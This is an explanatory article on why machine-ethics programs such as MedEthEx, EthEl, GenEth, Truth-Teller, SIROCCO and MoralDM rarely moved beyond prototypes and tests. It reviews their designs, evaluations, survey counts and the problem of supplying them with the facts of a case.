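# Why computational models of moral decision-making have rarely been put into practice

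## What are computational moral decision models, and how many reached practice?

A computational moral decision model is a program or formula that takes a described situation and returns a moral verdict, a ranking or a choice. Researchers have built such models since the 1990s, mostly within machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines decide or act ethically. Some models apply written rules, some compare a new case with settled ones, some compute a score from preferences that members of the public have stated, and some learn from very large collections of people's judgements. Few are known to have entered routine use. Whether this is a failure depends on which programs one counts and on what their builders were trying to do.

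### A robot and a refused dose

Suppose a robot in an assisted-living home brings a resident her pill, and she refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, remind her again later, or report it to a doctor. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program for this situation and installed it in Nao, a small humanoid robot. They described it in *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in Scientific American.

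An overseer, typically a physician, enters five things in advance: when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before that benefit is lost. The program uses these to calculate how far each available action would satisfy or violate the duties to secure the benefit, prevent the harm and respect the patient's autonomy. These levels change over time, so a refusal that the robot should accept at noon may need to be reported by evening. The program then follows the principle that it should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

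The Andersons later enlarged the scheme. Their slides for a talk, hosted by Internet2 (2017), score six actions against seven duties. In the situation shown, notifying an overseer scores −2 on respect for autonomy, warning the patient −1 and reminding her 0. The program selects reminding, which is also the only one of the six with a positive score for honouring commitments.

### The four parts of a model

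Any computational moral decision model needs a source of moral content, a description of the case, a method of reaching a verdict, and permission to act on that verdict.

The care robot's moral content came from medical ethics and from cases in which people had already settled the right answer. Other builders have used professional codes, philosophical theories or public opinion. Using public opinion requires elicitation, which means obtaining people's moral judgements in a form that a model can use. The usual method is the pairwise comparison, a question that asks which of two options or people should be preferred. For example, a researcher might ask which of two patients should come first in a kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The same person may answer the same question differently on another occasion, and the rate at which this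 happens is called response instability. People also disagree with one another, so the model needs aggregation, a way of combining differing judgements into one decision or one set of weights.

Describing the case takes a good deal of moral judgement. Nao's program doesn't have to work out how bad a missed dose would be, because the physician has already put a value on it. If that value is wrong, a sound principle will produce the wrong action.

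The Andersons used inductive logic, which infers a general rule from examples. Other programs deduce a verdict from fixed rules, pick the action with the highest score, or pass the case through a neural network. Whatever the technique, builders hope the system will generalise, meaning that it will give sound answers in cases unlike those on which it was built or trained.

A robot can get the answer right and still lack permission to act. Moor's philosophical essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives the example of a robot that is competent to choose somebody's next meal, although the person would still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. The general term for what the robot lacks is legitimacy, which a decision procedure has when the people it affects have reason to accept it as authorised. Permission can also be partial. The Andersons' earlier program, MedEthEx, only advised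 a nurse on whether to press a patient who had refused treatment, and the nurse could ignore the advice (Nallur, 2020, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*), whereas Nao sends the email itself.

Researchers have paid less attention to this last part than to the other three. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) organises the field around five questions. The first is how much autonomy machines can and should have in making ethical judgements, but the survey excludes that question from its scope.

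### Designs, and levels of ethical agent

The standard classification of these models as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005). A top-down model starts from stated moral principles, a bottom-up model learns from examples of judgements, and a hybrid combines the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off. Top-down systems behave predictably, but somebody has to turn loosely worded principles into precise instructions and may lose or distort their meaning. Bottom-up systems avoid that translation but need consistently labelled examples, and they may learn the wrong rule or make mistakes outside their training data.

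These labels are not entirely firm, because a principle learned from cases can later be applied like any other rule. Tolmeijer and colleagues class MedEthEx as a hybrid, since it combines given duties with a learned principle, but they class the Andersons' eldercare system as top-down, although it took its principle from MedEthEx.

Moor's distinction cuts across this one and matters more for counting. He describes four levels:

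- An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are cash machines that must pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn pilots of the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information, and adjusts general principles to the situation in hand.
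- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor thinks of explicit agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A related distinction is between moral performance, which is giving acceptable moral answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A cash machine, for example, performs well enough without containing any representation of honesty.

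How many models reached practice depends on which level of ethical agent is counted. Implicit ethical agents are everywhere, so if they count, there is no failure to explain. If only something close to full agency counts, the answer is zero by definition; *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) remarks that the stronger notions of an artificial moral agent may describe a class that is currently empty. The question is only interesting for the explicit level, where the moral content is written down or learned as such and somebody could inspect or dispute it. This level includes robots but also simpler tools, such as formulas that rank patients for donated organs by stated weights, some of which have been used in practice.

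### A ladder of transfer

Transfer to practice means routine use by an institution or product in real decisions, beyond a prototype, a study or a public demonstration. Since a model can stop at several points on the way, it helps to have a ladder with four rungs:

1. **Prototype.** The program runs, or could run, on examples that its builders chose.
2. **Test against judgement.** Somebody compares its answers with those of experts or lay people.
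3. **Field trial.** Real users try it on real cases for a limited time.
4. **Routine use.** An institution or product relies on it in ordinary decisions.

Engineers use a more detailed version of the same idea, called technology readiness levels, which run from basic research at level 1 to a proven system in operation at level 9. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, NASA devised the levels and the European Commission later adopted them.

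On the four-rung ladder, the care robot is a prototype. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) took the approach further in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* by running it in both a simulated and a real robot, but this is still some way from a trial with residents. MedEthEx is one rung higher because its builders checked its answers against expert opinion, though Nallur reports that nobody ever tested it with human users in its intended setting. The ladder measures only uptake, so a crude formula can be on the top rung because a committee voted for it, without having passed through the lower ones.

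### What the surveys counted

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most careful count of the field, though it is now dated. They included papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and either implemented a system or described one in enough detail to implement, and they excluded pure theory, books, theses, slides and unpublished work. Their search of eight library databases combined "implementation" with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" and "artificial moral agents", and 37 of the 706 results met the criteria. They then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new. The final count was 49 papers from 1994 to 2018, describing 48 machines.

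Over half of these papers offer no evaluation or only an informal one, usually a few worked examples or a remark that the results look reasonable. The rest are split about evenly between tests and formal proofs, so roughly a quarter of the sample was tested. A few of those tests measured the models against laws instead of people's judgements. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is morally right or that anyone accepts it.

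The figures on usability are worse. Only 27% of the machines process their input automatically. For the others, a person has to prepare each case by hand, perhaps as a string of numbers or a set of logical statements, which a nurse probably couldn't do in the middle of a shift. About one machine in five has a user interface, and fewer than 17% let the user give feedback. Tolmeijer and colleagues fairly point out that many of the machines were prototypes whose builders cared more about the ethics than about the user.

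The survey does not give a rate of adoption, because it sorts machines by ethical theory, technique, evaluation and usability and has no category for whether anybody used them. It also counts publications rather than products, so it would miss a moral component that a company built into a product without publishing anything, or a hospital's allocation formula written by people who had never heard of machine ethics. Its 48 "machines" also include some that nobody built, such as Utilibot, a household robot that Tolmeijer and colleagues call "a realistic thought experiment". *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) adds that reviews of the work before 2020 tend to leave out agents that learn from rewards and punishments.

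Zhong and colleagues cover more recent work, but they aimed for a representative selection of papers rather than an exhaustive one, so their proportions do not extend the earlier series. They add a comparison by design. Nearly half of the top-down papers they examined have no evaluation, whereas most of the bottom-up papers have one. (They do not count walking through an example as an evaluation, so their "none" includes some of what Tolmeijer and colleagues called "informal".) They suspect that many top-down proposals went untested because the researchers never finished implementing them. Bottom-up models are easier to evaluate, since a model trained on people's judgements can be scored against more judgements of the same kind. Shared test sets have also multiplied with the spread of large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer and act on instructions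 in ordinary language. Even so, Zhong and colleagues found no standard measure across the field, and many researchers still invent their own criteria. Better scoring makes the second rung easier to reach, but a model that scores well may still never reach users.

### Is that a failure?

Comparable research on the whole does no better at reaching practice, so a low rate of transfer would not call for a special explanation. Of the 1,263 studies reviewed in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025), 74% were at readiness level 4 or below, and 25 (2%) integrated a model into clinical work. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* covers 86 studies of AI for taking medical histories and sorting patients by urgency, two of which were at the stage of integration. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) found five field deployments in 112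 papers on AI agents for social good.

The 2020 survey covers too few machines to show by itself that moral models reach practice less often than medical ones, even if all 48 machines in its sample stayed in the laboratory. If moral models reached practice at the 2% rate of intensive-care models, one would expect about one success among 48 machines, and the chance of seeing none would be nearly 40%.

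Whether an unused model counts as a failure also depends on what its builders wanted. Moor argues that building an explicit ethical robot would be worthwhile as a theoretical exercise because it forces people to examine their own ethical theories. A program written for that purpose has not failed if no hospital uses it. The Andersons, however, wanted learned principles to guide the behaviour of real robots around real patients, so without field trials, projects like theirs have fallen short of their own aims. The claim of failure therefore applies to a smaller group than the surveys cover, namely explicit models that were built for use and reached a prototype or a test but went no further.

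The main dates are these, with the highest rung on record where the entry is a model.

| Year | Event | Highest rung on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Truth-Teller, a program that compares cases about telling the truth | Test against judgement |
| 2003 | SIROCCO, which retrieves relevant rules and past cases in engineering ethics | Test against judgement |
| 2005 | Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs set out in *Artificial morality* | |
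| 2006 | MedEthEx, an adviser on refused treatment | Test against judgement |
| 2010 | The Andersons' account of Nao and the refused dose | Prototype |
| 2018 | The Moral Machine survey on driverless-car dilemmas, and a model learned from its answers | Test against judgement |
| 2020 | The count of 48 machines by Tolmeijer and colleagues | |
| 2021 | Delphi, a neural network trained on crowd judgements of everyday situations | Test against judgement |
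| 2025 | The survey by Zhong and colleagues | |
| 2026 | Five field deployments among 112 papers in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* | |

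## Why did rule-based ethics programs stay in the laboratory?

Rule-based ethics programs apply moral principles that are either written down or derived from cases with agreed answers. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built five of these programs in about ten years: Jeremy, W.D., MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth. They designed each later one partly to fix faults in an earlier one, so the series gives a fair idea of which problems better programming could solve.

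### From moral arithmetic to competing duties

Jeremy, a program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), is named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure when everyone affected counts equally. For each action and each person affected, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure (scored from 2 to −2) and one of three levels of likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose an action is very likely to please one person somewhat, and somewhat likely to upset another person badly. It scores (1 × 0.8) + (−2 × 0.5) = −0.2, so an alternative that affected nobody would rank higher, with a score of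 0.

The sums were easy, but the Andersons gave up on the theory because, like most ethicists, they thought it could justify violating one person's rights whenever the total came out higher. For instance, it could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

The program W.D. is named after W. D. Ross, a philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have seven basic duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross called these duties prima facie, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the circumstances. He relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. W.D. replaced intuition with a weight for each duty. The user estimated how far an action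 satisfied or violated each duty, and the program added up the weighted estimates.

Fixed weights were too crude, and the reason is easiest to see in the cases the Andersons used for their next program.

### One refused antibiotic

MedEthEx deals only with whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the decision: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, is under no outside pressure, and is not acting from something like pain or an irrational fear.

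In one case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. He refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication.

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Accept minus try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +2 | +3 |

A simple total would favour trying again, by 3 to −2. The ethicists' answer was to accept the refusal, since the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. MedEthEx reaches the same answer by a rule that it learned from cases. Under this rule, one action is preferable to the other if it meets at least one of four conditions:

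- It is better by 3 or more on autonomy.
- It is better by 1 or more on avoiding harm, and worse by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is better by 3 or more on doing good, and worse by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is worse by no more than 1 on avoiding harm, 3 on doing good and 1 on autonomy.

Accepting the refusal meets the first condition. Trying again is worse by 3 on autonomy, so it meets none of the conditions. In ordinary language, the rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would allow any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

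In a second case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The ethicists' answer was to try again to persuade him. Compared with accepting his refusal, this is better by 2 on avoiding harm, better by 2 on doing good and worse by 2 on autonomy. For a weighted sum to agree, harm and good together must weigh more than autonomy. But for the antibiotic case to come out right, four times the combined weight of harm and good must be less than three times the weight of autonomy. No set of positive weights can meet both requirements, so the Andersons turned to inductive logic, which can learn separate conditions.

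MedEthEx learned its rule from only four cases and four counterexamples that its builders made by swapping the right and wrong actions. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, only 18 cases were possible, and the rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. The accepted answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The test showed that four of these judgements were enough to infer the rest, but it did not involve patients, nurses or ethicists with a different outlook.

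It also took the scores as given. In nine of the 18 cases the refusal is fully autonomous, and in all nine the first condition is enough to recommend accepting it. If a nurse decides that the religious patient is under pressure from his family, the autonomy score for accepting falls from +2 to +1, the margin falls from 3 to 2, and the rule recommends trying again. MedEthEx helps by converting the nurse's answers to a series of questions into scores, but she still has to work out for herself whether the family is pressing him, which is the hard part of the case.

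### GenEth and its five ethicists

MedEthEx used duties and scales that its builders chose in advance. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tried to get these from a dialogue with an ethicist too. GenEth starts with no list of duties. The ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores two actions on them and marks the better action. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider scale.

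The rule grows in a similar way. It begins by approving every action over every other, and the program raises the rule's thresholds until it no longer approves any action that the ethicist marked as worse. If that also rules out an action marked as better, the program adds another condition to let that action back in. The main example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver alone. A single threshold on respect for the driver's autonomy is enough for this case. In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over, which requires a separate condition about staying in lane.

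After six such cases GenEth had a rule with five conditions, and the rule still had gaps. One condition makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, whatever else happens, and another does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back, the lane condition favours taking control and the harm condition favours leaving the driver alone, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything a car might meet. They expected further cases to refine the rule, which is probably right, but somebody has to think of those cases first.

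GenEth had a better test than MedEthEx. Five ethicists answered 28 questions on reminding patients about medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The 88% somewhat overstates independent agreement, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned. For these, the test measured whether other ethicists shared the trainer's opinions, which is weak evidence that the rule could handle new cases.

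Patients' refusal of treatment, the question MedEthEx addressed, was the most disputed of the four topics. Eight years earlier, Anderson and colleagues had chosen medical ethics partly because its experts agreed with one another more than experts in other fields did.

### Robots with an ethical check

Other researchers built moral reasoning into robots, usually as a separate layer that checks what the rest of the system is about to do. Dennis and Fisher (2018) compared several of these designs, including one of their own, in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*.

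Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It intercepts any command involving lethal force, puts the facts in logical form and compares them with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

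Arkin's group tried the governor in case studies that supplied the facts about the target. They acknowledged "a major assumption", that a machine could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle. The governor's vetoes depend on correct identification, which the case studies did not test. Arkin and a colleague later adapted the design for the care of people with Parkinson's disease. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss cues that they would normally read in a face. The new governor monitors patient and caregiver for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and intervenes with a remark or a gesture.

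Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used prediction instead of a list of prohibitions. Their robot simulates the outcome of each action it could take, including where nearby people are likely to go. It scores each outcome by how close the people come to danger, how close the robot does, and how near the robot gets to its goal, then takes the action with the best weighted total. In the 2014 trials, small wheeled robots represented people and a hole in the arena represented the danger. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot reliably blocked its path. When two headed for it at once, the robot kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. A later version ran on Nao, the humanoid that the Andersons also used, and for practical reasons it simulated only a sample of the possible actions.

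Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wanted a guarantee about how ETHAN would behave. ETHAN is their system for emergencies in which an unmanned aircraft has to consider plans that nobody checked in advance. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the rules it would break, such as "do not collide with people" or "do not collide with aircraft". ETHAN chooses the plan whose worst breach is least serious. If plans tie, it chooses the one with fewer breaches.

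To verify this, the researchers used model checking, in which software works through every possible run of a model of the system. They replaced the planner with a component that generated plans with random labels, so that the check covered every combination. Dennis and Slavkovik report in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that ETHAN selected a plan only if all the alternatives carried labels for more serious breaches. Worked examples could not have shown this for every case. But the proof does not establish that the labels are correct. It would still hold if the planner failed to detect a crowd and marked a field as empty, and ETHAN then steered the aircraft into the crowd.

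Work on a simplified version of Winfield's robot showed how wide this gap can be. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield modelled the robot on a five-by-five grid, and an extension of the model calculated the robot's chances of rescuing a person who might move in various ways. The calculation was correct for the grid, but its results differed greatly from those of the physical experiments, largely because the grid was so unlike the arena.

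### The missing step from the world to the facts

All these systems reason about a situation only after somebody or something else has described it. A nurse did this for MedEthEx, the scenario's writer for the governor, and the planner for ETHAN. Dennis and Fisher found that the published case studies either used very simple methods of gathering evidence or relied on some "oracle" that supplied the facts in a suitable form. Dennis and Slavkovik found the assumption that the facts would be supplied throughout the literature, though few researchers stated it as openly as Arkin's group. They regarded "ethical situation awareness", a machine's ability to recognise the morally relevant features of its surroundings, as a key open problem.

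Better sensors would help with only part of this, since different moral features need different kinds of evidence. Simulation can predict a collision well, but it can't show whether an action would undermine somebody's autonomy, and it is unlikely to show what a family would regard as a breach of privacy. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home, which ought to make sure that she knows the risks and then leave her alone. The robot needs to be able to start a conversation to find out what she knows and perhaps how strongly she wants to smoke, but most of the systems they examined could only veto or rank actions that another component proposed.

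Short time limits make rule-based ethics programs harder to use outside the laboratory. A program advising a committee could take several minutes, and the Parkinson's governor also has some leeway, but a robot trying to stop an accident has only a fraction of a second.

Rule-based programs did well on some other requirements, including explanation and verification. Dennis and Fisher argue that people will put up with an unexplained detour from a satnav, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. GenEth can identify the condition that decided a case and the example it came from, and ETHAN's choices can be formally verified. Dennis and Fisher proposed splitting the work between a central "arbiter", which applies the moral rules, and separate modules that each collect evidence about one feature. This would allow engineers to verify the rules independently of the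 evidence. But they also said that the design solved none of the challenges they had listed. It separates the missing step from the rest of the program, which helps organise research but does not make a robot ready for use in a care home.

Disagreement about principles was another obstacle, though probably a smaller one for these systems. According to UConn Today, Susan Anderson said in 2010 that there was no agreement on which principles to program into machines. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, rejected the Andersons' choice of Ross. The Andersons liked his theory because it allows for "needed exceptions" to absolute rules, and Lucas and Comstock replied that this assumes in advance which exceptions are needed. They defended a form of utilitarianism, the theory the Andersons had used in Jeremy and then abandoned. Such a dispute need not affect a pill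 reminder, because people who disagree about foundations often agree about cases. GenEth's ethicists disagreed with one another on 11 of the 28 questions, but on each of those most of them still agreed with the program.

### The narrow-domain reply, and EthEl

The Andersons relied on this kind of agreement. In *Scientific American* they argued that robots do limited jobs, that ethicists would mostly agree about the situations those jobs involve, and that a machine should not decide alone where ethicists disagree. Susan Anderson repeated the point in an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). She expected these systems to work, for the foreseeable future, in particular domains with only a few relevant features, so nobody would need a complete theory of ethics before building them.

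The couple used to hold that machines should not act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, because such decisions are controversial. By the time of the interview, she had made an exception for driverless cars, arguing that they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and that the public could settle the disputed cases by majority vote. That may be right, but it means relying on public opinion instead of expert consensus in those cases.

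EthEl, the medication-reminding program that the Andersons installed in Nao, is a fairer test of their reply. It has a narrow task and three duties to balance. It also largely solves the problem of describing each case, because the physician enters the stakes in advance and nobody has to score anything at the bedside.

It manages this by leaving something out. Under MedEthEx's rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. The robot's version of the rule has no such condition, and none of the values that the physician enters concerns the patient's reasons for refusing. A resident who refuses a pill on religious grounds and one who has heard a false rumour about it would get the same treatment. This is easier to defend in a robot than in a nurse, since all the robot does is remind the patient or email a doctor, who can then ask. But it means that the domain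 became manageable partly because the hardest judgement in it went back to a person. It also makes the moral reasoning look dispensable: the time at which EthEl should report a refusal follows from the physician's numbers, so she could simply have entered a deadline. (Whether anyone needed such a system is a question for a later section.)

The difficulties returned when the Andersons widened the task. In 2010 the full EthEl, which would make rounds, run errands and fetch a nurse for a resident in distress, was still a plan. A later eldercare robot chose among six actions, and Dennis and Fisher count 13 regions in its rule, each for a different combination of features. Some features, such as "good", were much harder to measure than the robot's readiness, which depends mostly on battery charge. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) still argued that people are more likely to agree on how machines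 should treat them than on how they should treat one another. Even if they are right, such agreement was enough to build EthEl but not to bring it to any known trial with residents.

ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot, has since brought part of EthEl's job into people's homes. It keeps track of its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user is unwell. Its designers fixed some of its limits in advance. For example, it cannot manage the user's money, even if asked. In Moor's terms, that kind of safeguard belongs to an implicit ethical agent, whereas the Andersons had set out to build an explicit one.

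## What did programs that reason from past cases achieve?

The Andersons' later programs used cases to learn a rule and then no longer needed them. Other researchers wrote programs that keep the cases and compare each new problem with them directly, much as a common-law judge compares a dispute with earlier decisions. Ethicists call this method casuistry. *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics* (Harris, 2004) groups it with techniques that rely on moral intuitions instead of moral theories.

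Case-based reasoning appealed to programmers because principles are too loosely worded to settle cases by deduction. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) counted law and practical ethics among the fields in which people can support a decision with arguments but cannot prove it correct. They drew on a procedure that the medical ethicist Carson Strong proposed in 1988. The reasoner identifies the relevant principles and duties, lists the available actions, and works out how cases of this type can differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm case, real or imagined, in which that action would be justified, and asks which paradigm the problem most resembles. This avoids having to decide in advance how much harm outweighs how much autonomy, though someone must still decide what makes two cases alike.

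### Two dilemmas about honesty

Truth-Teller, which Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction she needs. In the other, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit.

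The program takes each story as a network of symbols, not as text. The network lists the people involved, their relationships (from a set of about 80), the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. Every reason belongs to one of four general types: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Truth-Teller then works in four phases.

1. **Alignment.** It matches similar reasons across the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ in detail, but both are about fairness, so they match at that level.
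2. **Qualification.** It marks what strengthens or weakens each reason. One reason is stronger than another if more is at stake, or if it is ahead on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and behind on none. The two fairness reasons are equal except that a lawyer owes a client more trust and duty than a coach owes opposing players, so fairness counts for more in Victor's case.
3. **Marshalling.** It decides what kind of comparison this is and selects the points worth making.
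4. **Interpretation.** It turns those points into prose.

The resulting text gives reasons on both sides, but the program never recommends what anyone should do. Victor has the stronger duty of fairness, but Terry would also be setting an example for children, and his motives are unselfish, whereas Victor might be honest partly to win goodwill. When the program compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for his next victim's address, it treats the dilemmas as hard to compare because a life is at stake in only one of them.

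McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's work from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The first batch mixed the program's comparisons of 20 randomly chosen pairs of cases with two comparisons written by people, and the ethicists did not know which were which. A second batch compared Victor's case with five others.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
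|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts beat one of the human texts on all three measures. That is a respectable result for 1995, but two human texts are too few for a firm comparison, and the people and the program did not write about the same pairs. One of the five graders was Strong, whose procedure had inspired the work.

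Several graders complained that the program took every fact as fixed and so never tested what would change if the facts were different. They also doubted some of its abstract matches. One ethicist questioned why improving one's professional status and making money should count as the same reason just because both produce a benefit. McLaren and Ashley conceded that people may normally look for exact matches when they compare dilemmas, in which case much of the program's hierarchy of reasons would be irrelevant.

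### Precedents for engineers

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, worked with real decisions, whereas Truth-Teller's cases were stories that no authority had ruled on. The decisions came from the Board of Ethical Review, which the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, set up in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to particular situations. The board has seven members, all licensed engineers, and by the society's count it has issued more than 650 opinions.

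The code requires engineers to put public safety first, but no list of conditions could define exactly when that duty applies. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, observed that experts instead link a principle to specific facts whenever they explain a decision. Over many decisions, these links define the principle by example. He built SIROCCO to test whether such links help predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem.

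Two of the board's own cases show what the task involves. In case 90-5, as NSPE summarises it, tenants are suing a building's owner over defects that make their flats less pleasant to live in. The owner's attorney hires an engineer to inspect the building and testify. The engineer finds more serious, structural defects that he believes put the tenants in immediate danger. The attorney tells him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he complies. The board had to decide whether complying was ethical.

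A year earlier, in NSPE's *BER 89-7* (1989), an engineer had also learned of safety violations and, because of his agreement with the client, told no third party. The opinion cites section I.1 of the code, on the safety, health and welfare of the public, and section II.1.a. The board also considered section III.4, on confidential information. It held that the engineer's duties to the client and the public conflicted, and that he acted unethically by not telling the authorities.

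A useful retrieval program should therefore start from the facts of 90-5 (an engineer finds a danger, someone acting for the client demands silence, the engineer stays silent) and return 89-7 and those three sections. A search for shared words might do this too, but it could just as easily return an unrelated dispute about apartment buildings. The reader still has to decide whether it matters that the engineer in 89-7 was bound by an agreement, while a lawyer had told the engineer in 90-5 what the law required.

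To use SIROCCO, someone first has to describe the new case in a formal language, which *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) calls "limited but expressive". The program then retrieves candidate cases in two stages and compares them by structure, meaning how people, actions and events are related. In McLaren's tests, SIROCCO beat both a version of itself without the links between principles and facts and a program that searched the full text of the cases. The first comparison is more informative because the two versions differed only in those links, which must therefore have produced the improvement.

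SIROCCO sometimes gave advice when it had nothing relevant to suggest. McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, added three rules for recognising when even the nearest past cases were too different from the problem, and SIROCCO's overall performance improved. This is a sensible safeguard for any program that works from precedent, because there is always a nearest case, even when it isn't relevant.

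SIROCCO has no known record of routine use. Reluctance to let a machine make moral decisions cannot be the reason, because SIROCCO did not make any. It was built to help engineers and students analyse cases, and Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that both of McLaren's programs avoid moral judgements and supply information for a human user. If doubts about whether machines should make moral decisions were the main obstacle to using computational models of moral decision-making, a reference tool like SIROCCO should have been easy to put into practice.

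A more ordinary explanation is that SIROCCO's advantage over simpler tools was not worth the effort of using it. Today anyone can search the board's opinions by subject, keyword, year or section of the code. An engineer worried about confidentiality can look up the opinions on section III.4. SIROCCO might find a better set of precedents, but she would first have to learn its language and translate her problem into it.

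### Bombs, trolleys, and Jack and Jill

MoralDM did reach verdicts. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues at Northwestern University introduced it in 2008 to model how people make moral decisions, including ones that seem inconsistent. For example, if a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant, most people think it acceptable to throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person, but not to throw one person onto the bomb. Either act would kill one person and save nine. One common explanation is the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids harm as the means of preventing it.

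*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) describes MoralDM, a program that combined rules with analogy. The rules came from psychological research, such as the finding that many people treat killing as wrong regardless of what it achieves. For the analogies, the program compared the new dilemma with every solved one, looking for shared relationships, and made the choice that most of the solved cases suggested. If rules and analogy disagreed, the program followed the rules. In an experiment on eight dilemmas, analogy alone matched the majority answer from a psychological study at most 75% of the time.

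Blass and Forbus reran the eight dilemmas with a new version of the program that merged similar cases into generalisations. A detail found in only a few of the merged cases, such as the bomb, lost its influence, while the relationships the cases shared remained. The dilemmas formed four pairs that were easy to confuse, like the two about the bomb. The program solved each dilemma when it had the other seven to learn from.

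The program got a perfect score partly because it could not give a wrong answer in this experiment. It discarded any analogy that contradicted known facts about the new case, so it either answered correctly or failed to answer. More importantly, rules had already determined whether each death was a means or a side effect before the program drew any analogies. Blass and Forbus correctly say that the program followed double effect without being given the principle explicitly, but it had been given the one distinction on which the principle depends. They hoped that later versions would learn such facts too, and they called their results preliminary.

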